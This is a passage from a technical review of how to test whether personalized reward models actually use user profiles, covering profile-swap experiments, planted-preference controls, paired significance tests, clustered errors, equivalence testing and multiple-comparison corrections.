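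Bose and colleagues varied disagreement directly by simulating users whose preferences were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models. When most users followed just one of the ten, LoRe was 7.4 points more accurate than a shared reward function. When users had more similar mixtures, its advantage was 2.8 points. These results fit the same pattern, though it is unclear whether the preprocessing bug affected them.

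High disagreement between users doesn't guarantee a gain, however. One method in *When Personalization Meets Reality* puts a user ID at the start of the prompt. It failed to learn the users' preferences on P-SOUPS, and more training data didn't help. These users disagreed about almost everything and other methods could tell them apart, so the null result was due to the method rather than a lack of differences between users.

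### Does disagreement explain the contrast?

Agreement among users may partly explain why a profile swap has little effect, but the PRISM data do not directly show whether it does. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dataset's participants wrote their own prompts and then rated up to four responses. Two people therefore seldom judged the same pair, so it is hard to count how often they disagree. Eldagla and colleagues give no disagreement rate for either of their datasets.

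The way researchers collected the PRISM responses may have hidden some differences between users. The language models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so the nurse and the engineer would have had little chance to show that one likes short answers and the other likes long ones.

The prompts may also carry some of the same information about users as the personal terms, as with the nurse's "quick question". Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so even a model trained on everyone's pooled choices can partly tailor its answers to each person.

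The amount of data per user differs at least as much. If the pairs are spread evenly over users, the three datasets in the table have roughly 9,000 to 42,000 pairs per user, compared with a median of 225 in the Community Alignment sample and far fewer in PRISM. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, which makes their tastes easier to learn. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the TL;DR annotators supplied tens of thousands of choices each and personalization still gained little.

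Kirk and colleagues ran a separate check on PRISM with language models instead of reward models. They trained one model on everyone's choices and another that also learned a vector for each person. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and compared the models without knowing which was which. They preferred both to a generic model, but the personal vectors brought only marginal gains over training on pooled choices. This training adjusted the language model's weights, so the null result on PRISM doesn't seem to come only from RBD's fixed embeddings. However, both studies had the same small number of choices per person, and people's tastes may have changed in two years.

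Another paper, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), reports gains on PRISM. In its tests, combining shared reward functions for each user improved AUC-ROC by 10 to 15 percent over a single reward function, even with fewer than ten answers from a new user. AUC-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Kirk and colleagues cite this method among those that researchers typically evaluate with simulated users, whose choices may be easier to predict than real people's.

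Even results on real PRISM choices may not be comparable. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* keeps 723 of the users, drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10 percent, and selects pairs on which language-model judges disagree. Both filters remove pairs where a profile would add little, so the gain of about 3 points from past choices could be near zero on the full dataset.

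PRISM's users differ in at least one way that pairwise accuracy can't detect. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted two numbers for each participant: how high their ratings usually were and how strongly the ratings rose with a reward model's score. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6 percent compared with using one formula for everybody. Pairwise accuracy was 68.34 percent either way, because the correction only shifts and stretches each person's predicted ratings without changing their order.

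### Planting a preference in one's own data

Before a tester concludes that users agree, it makes sense to check whether the same test would have found a difference of a plausible size. The tester can do this by changing some of the recorded choices in existing pairs. The procedure below adapts the controls of Eldagla and colleagues, but changes these labels instead of embeddings, so the model still reads real responses.

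1. Pick a taste that could plausibly occur, such as a liking for short answers. Assign it to a random half of the users, and assign the opposite taste to the other half, so that a model can't predict the planted choices without knowing the user.
2. Select a fixed share of each user's pairs in which the responses differ clearly in length. Record the shorter response as chosen for one half of the users and the longer one for the other half. Leave the remaining pairs alone.
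3. Put the taste into the profiles in the way real tastes would appear there. Past choices used as a profile should include some of the changed ones. A written profile might say that someone reads on a phone between shifts.
4. Retrain the model with the same settings and the same number of pairs per user, and swap profiles between the two halves.
5. Repeat with smaller and larger shares of changed pairs, including none.

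The test pairs also need the planted choices. All pairs from one prompt should go into either the training set or the test set, not both, because otherwise the model could memorize which response won.

The earlier formula, gap = d × (2a − 1), gives the expected gap. If the planted taste decides 10 percent of the pairs and the model predicts 80 percent of those choices correctly, a swap with someone of the opposite taste lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points. With random donors, about half of whom share the user's taste, the gap would be about 3 points.

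Repeating the test at several strengths shows how weak a taste it can detect. For example, the real data might give a gap of 0.2 points, while planting a taste in 2, 5 and 10 percent of the pairs gives gaps of 0.3, 1.5 and 6 points. The real result is then good evidence against opposing tastes of this kind that affect 10 percent of the pairs, but weak evidence against those that affect 2 percent, because the model barely responded to them when they were planted.

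If the model misses even a strong planted taste, the tester can state the taste outright in the profile. If a gap appears only then, this suggests that the model can follow a profile but couldn't infer the taste from the earlier hints. If there is still no gap, the likely problem is the model or its training. Adding more pairs per user would show whether the problem was too little data.

A model can easily learn the preferences of two groups that differ only in whether they like long or short answers. A harder test gives each user a different mixture of several preferences and makes some of the planted choices inconsistent, as real people's are. It also helps to include a preference that depends on the situation, such as short answers to practical questions and long ones to questions about history. If a model detects the simple preference but misses the conditional one, real users may still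 differ in ways it can't represent.

As a negative control, the tester can shuffle the planted profiles among users before training, so that they no longer match the planted choices. The gap on unseen users should then disappear. If it doesn't, something other than the planted taste is producing it, and the tester can't trust the gaps from the earlier runs.

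## How large must a gap be before it counts?

Suppose a reward model predicts the user's choice on 560 of 800 pairs with users' own profiles and on 536 with donors' profiles, an accuracy gap of 3 percentage points. Another 800 pairs would have given a somewhat different gap, so the tester needs to know whether chance alone could produce one this large.

### Why the comparison is paired

Both runs use the same 800 pairs, and many pairs are easy or hard whichever profile the model receives. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question, because the shared difficulty then cancels out. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 800 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the gap would be about 3 ± 4.5 points, which includes zero.

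The calculation needs the number of pairs that changed in each direction:

| | Right with donor's profile | Wrong with donor's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Right with own profile | 488 | 72 |
| Wrong with own profile | 48 | 192 |

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 120 pairs that changed. If the swap had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these pairs would be equally likely to have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so we would expect about 60 in each direction. Instead, 72 went from right to wrong and 48 went from wrong to right. If the swap had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time, so the gap is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

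With b pairs going from right to wrong, c going from wrong to right and n pairs in total, the 95 percent interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 3.0 ± 2.7 points, or 0.3 to 5.7. The gap is probably real, but it could be tiny or almost twice the measured size.

The precision of the measured gap depends mostly on how many pairs change. The table shows the interval for a test with 800 pairs and the number of pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of a significant result when the true gap is 2 points.

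| Pairs that change between right and wrong | Interval with 800 pairs | Pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.5 points | about 980 |
| 15% | ±2.7 points | about 2,940 |
| 30% | ±3.8 points | about 5,890 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many pairs. Miller calculates that an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The assumptions behind that figure are equivalent to about 11 percent of pairs changing result in the tests described here.

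### Several pairs from one user

These calculations treat every pair as independent, but pairs from the same user usually aren't. In a derangement, each user gets one donor's profile. If the nurse's donor wants the opposite of what she wants, many of her pairs will go from right to wrong together. Twenty pairs from her therefore contain less information than one pair from each of twenty users.

Miller gives a formula for the standard error that allows for groups of pairs from the same user. Let d be 1 for a pair that goes from right to wrong, −1 for one that goes from wrong to right, and 0 for one that doesn't change. The tester subtracts the average of d from each pair's value, adds up the results for each user, squares each user's total, and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of pairs. The 95 percent interval is the average of d plus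 or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Miller found that grouping questions by passage when calculating the standard error made it 3.05 times larger on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was only 1.10 times larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

In the invented example, suppose the 800 pairs come from 40 users with 20 pairs each, and values of d from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. The interval then widens from ±2.7 to about ±4.6 points, and the 3-point gap is no longer significant.

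Resampling users gives a similar interval without a formula. The tester draws 40 users at random, allowing repeats, keeps all of each user's pairs, and computes the gap. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the gaps form the interval. Resampling individual pairs instead would separate pairs that belong to the same user and make the interval too narrow.

Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones.

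### Different donors and training runs

Resampling users doesn't show what would have happened if the nurse had received someone else's profile. The tester can find out by drawing new derangements, which requires no retraining. With 40 users, the tester only needs to score each of the 800 pairs once with every profile, which takes 32,000 scorings, and can then look up the result of any derangement in the stored scores.

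Averaging the gap over many derangements gives a better estimate than using any single one, and the spread of the gaps shows how much the choice of donors matters. The same scores can be used for a permutation test. If it makes no difference whose profile the model receives, the score under the correct assignment of profiles should not stand out from the scores under shuffled assignments.

For example, the tester could compare accuracy under the correct assignment of profiles to users with accuracy under 199 random assignments. If the correct assignment gives the highest accuracy of all 200, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. This calculation treats the correct assignment as one of the possible outcomes, so for this test the random assignments should be ordinary shuffles, which sometimes leave a user with their own profile.

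Romanova and colleagues used only one random derangement to test a news classifier, but they built three versions of their composite histories. They measured the gap for each version with three training seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The average gap had a standard deviation of 0.21 points between versions and 0.46 points between seeds. Random donors would probably vary more than these composites, which were all built to resemble the user's own history.

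The gap for a random donor's history also varied between training runs, at 10.7, 8.8 and 10.8 points with the three seeds. For similar donors it was 4.2, 2.4 and 4.1 points, so one run could give a gap almost twice as large as another.

Even fixing the seed doesn't make training repeatable. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a run with the same seed, the score fell from 0.7445 to 0.7346, a difference of about 16 articles out of 1,605. They attribute the drop to low-precision arithmetic that doesn't give exactly the same results each time. Swapping profiles within one trained model avoids this noise, but the result applies only to that model, so a claim about the training method needs several training runs.

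Romanova and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling both seeds and users, but three seeds can produce only ten different combinations. They therefore also calculated intervals from the three seeds' results alone. For similar donors, the interval was 2.1 to 5.2 points with resampling and 1.0 to 6.2 points from the seeds' results alone.

### When a small gap is evidence of no effect

A non-significant gap doesn't show that the model ignores the profile, because the test may have been too small to detect the effect. For example, *UXBench Pro* reports a change of −2.3 points on 258 pairs in its test of technical proficiency, with a p-value of 0.34. If it used McNemar's test, those figures are consistent with 17 changes in one direction and 11 in the other. The 95 percent interval would then run from about −6.3 to 1.7 points, which does not rule out a substantial effect.

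The placebo profile in *UXBench Pro* changed accuracy by 0.1 points, with a p-value of 1.000. On 800 pairs, that is a net change of one pair. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 if only one pair changed, but also if 51 pairs changed in one direction and 50 in the other, so the p-value can't show whether the placebo changed few of the model's choices or many.

An equivalence test can support a claim that the effect is negligible. Before looking at the results, the tester sets a margin, which here means the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The test succeeds if the 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. (The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level.)

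Suppose the margin is 2 points, the observed gap is 0.5 points, and 15 percent of pairs change. With 800 independent pairs, the 90 percent interval is −1.8 to 2.8 points. The gap is not significantly different from zero, but the test hasn't shown that it is negligible. With that many changes, 800 pairs are too few to show this for any observed gap, because the interval extends 2.25 points on each side, which is more than the margin. With 3,200 pairs, the same gap would have an interval of −0.6 to 1.6 points, which is within the margin, so the gap would count as negligible.

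The tester has to fix the margin in advance, since otherwise they could choose 3 points after seeing an upper limit of 2.8. The margin should also reflect how often users and donors disagree. Under the earlier formula, gap = d × (2a − 1), a gap of 2 points means that the model correctly predicts 53 percent of choices on conflict pairs if those pairs make up 30 percent of the test, but 67 percent if they make up 6 percent. A 2-point margin would be far too large in the second case. One solution is to set the margin as a fraction of the largest possible gap.

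Passing an equivalence test on accuracy shows only that the profile has little net effect, since flips in opposite directions can cancel out. A claim that the model ignores the profile also needs a limit on the flip rate, or on the average change in the margin between the two responses' scores.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Both come from an earlier method by Kaplan. For a reward model that samples its reasoning, the null test would compare two runs with the user's own profile, so any gap between them must come from random variation.

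Romanova and colleagues warn against treating their intervals for unseen users as equivalence tests. Their gap for similar donors was 0.65 points, but the interval reached 2.2, almost as large as the benefit of histories over the no-profile model in their main test.

### Whether the gap comes from a few users

An average gap of 10 points might mean that every user benefits a little or that a few benefit a lot. To distinguish these cases, Romanova and colleagues computed the gap between own and random histories separately for each of their 323 users. They then measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the effect is the same size for every user and approaches 1 if one user accounts for the whole effect.

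The coefficient was 0.761, and the tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for 51 percent of the total. These figures are weak evidence that the classifier personalizes for only a small minority, because each user had only about five test articles, so one changed prediction moves a user's accuracy by about 20 points. If a swap changed 15 percent of predictions at random, 44 percent of users with five articles would show no change, and others would show large ones.

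To find out how much concentration chance would produce, Romanova and colleagues simulated a population with one uniform effect by pooling the results for all articles and giving each user a random selection. The average Gini coefficient was 0.758, almost the same as the observed value. In a second simulation, they removed any systematic effect by randomly exchanging the results for own and swapped histories on each article. The coefficient rose to 0.791. Noise alone can therefore produce a high coefficient when there are so few articles per user.

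There was some evidence that the effect really differs between users. The standard deviation of users' effects was 0.323, compared with 0.294 in the simulated uniform population, and it was above the simulated value in all six training runs across two model sizes. But only three of the differences had p-values below 0.05, before any correction for multiple tests. The data can't show which users benefit. If 15 percent of pairs change, measuring one user's gap to within 10 points takes about 58 pairs from that user.

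*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied a similar problem with a reinforcement learning algorithm rather than a reward model. The algorithm was used in HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app for people with high blood pressure, where it decided up to five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. It learned separately for each user whether suggestions led to more steps.

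Ghosh and colleagues counted a user as apparently personalized if at least 90 percent of the algorithm's forecasts for that user favored sending a suggestion, or at least 90 percent favored not sending one. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this threshold. But the algorithm makes random choices and learns from their results, so such a pattern could also arise by chance.

The researchers reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of the same users, built so that suggestions had no effect on activity. About 20 percent of these trials produced a count more extreme than the observed 18, so the count alone was weak evidence of personalization.

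The direction of the forecasts was more informative. They favored sending suggestions for 17 of the 18 users, and no simulated trial had that many. When Ghosh and colleagues tested each user individually, they found that 13 had patterns that chance would rarely produce. The combined count did not reveal this because the simulations often produced users whose forecasts favored not sending suggestions. They describe the method as exploratory, and it relies on their model of user responses being correct.

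To adapt this to a reward model, the tester could shuffle the profiles among users, retrain the model, and count how many unseen users appear to benefit from their own profiles. Repeating this shows how many would appear to benefit by chance. It takes a lot of compute, since even 20 retrained models can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048.

### Invalid outputs and response order

Statistical tests can't correct a gap that comes from a fault in the measurement. For example, when a model writes out its judgments, the program that reads them often counts an output as wrong if it can't find a valid answer. Suppose a model's valid answers are 70 percent accurate, but its outputs are invalid 2 percent of the time with users' own profiles and 6 percent of the time with donors' profiles. Its measured accuracy falls from 68.6 to 65.8 percent, even though its valid answers are just as accurate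 after the swap.

Romanova and colleagues gave a language model users' histories as text and asked it to predict product ratings. The average error overall was 0.745 with no history, 1.032 with the user's own and 1.574 with a random user's. The share of numeric answers also fell, from 97.3 to about 90 percent. Among answers within the rating scale, the average error stayed between 0.666 and 0.719 whatever the history, so the overall gap is weaker evidence than it looks that the wrong history does harm.

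Errors in the program that reads the answers can also change the size of a gap. In a comparison of two ways to feed histories into the news classifier, proper checking of the outputs raised one version's accuracy from 73.0 to 77.5 percent and left the other's at 83.75 percent, so the difference shrank from 10.75 to 6.25 points. Testers should report the share of valid outputs for each profile condition and compute the gap a second time using only the pairs with valid outputs in both conditions.

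Position bias, a tendency to favor a response because it comes first or second, affects judges that read both responses together. In a pilot study, *UXBench Pro* found an average bias of only 0.028 in its reward model's preferences, but reversing the order changed 9.3 percent of its verdicts. A small average bias can hide many verdicts that depend on order. If a tester swapped the profiles and reversed the order at the same time, some changes caused by the order would look like effects of the profile.

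Keeping the order fixed prevents this confusion, but the bias remains, and a new profile might make it stronger or weaker. Running both orders is safer. *UXBench Pro* averages the two results in its main comparisons. For example, if a judge gives A a 70 percent chance of being better when A comes first and 40 percent when A comes second, the average is 55 percent. For its test on 800 pairs, *UXBench Pro* used one fixed order, with the preferred response on each side about equally often.

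### Testing many models or groups

A test at the 5 percent level has up to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64 percent.

*UXBench Pro* measured the effect of profiles on 19 evaluators across four groups of pairs, for 76 comparisons in total. In the style group, 16 of the 19 gains had p-values below 0.05, far more than chance would produce. In the other three groups, 4 of the 57 comparisons did (two gains and two drops), and chance alone could produce about three.

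The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so for 76 comparisons the threshold would be 0.05/76, or about 0.0007. Seven of the style gains in *UXBench Pro* remain significant after its Bonferroni correction, but no result in the other groups does. Even the 11.5-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on underlying needs could be due to chance. All 19 evaluators also judged the same 200 style pairs, so their gains are not 19 independent confirmations.

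Other corrections miss fewer real effects. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two of them. Suppose a tester compares four groups of users and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so only the first is significant.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first two are significant.
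- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares them in order with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. The first three are significant.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, which suits a search for groups to study further. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison the tester ran, including any the tester did not report. A tester who tries five kinds of donor on four groups has run 20 comparisons, even if they report only the largest gap.
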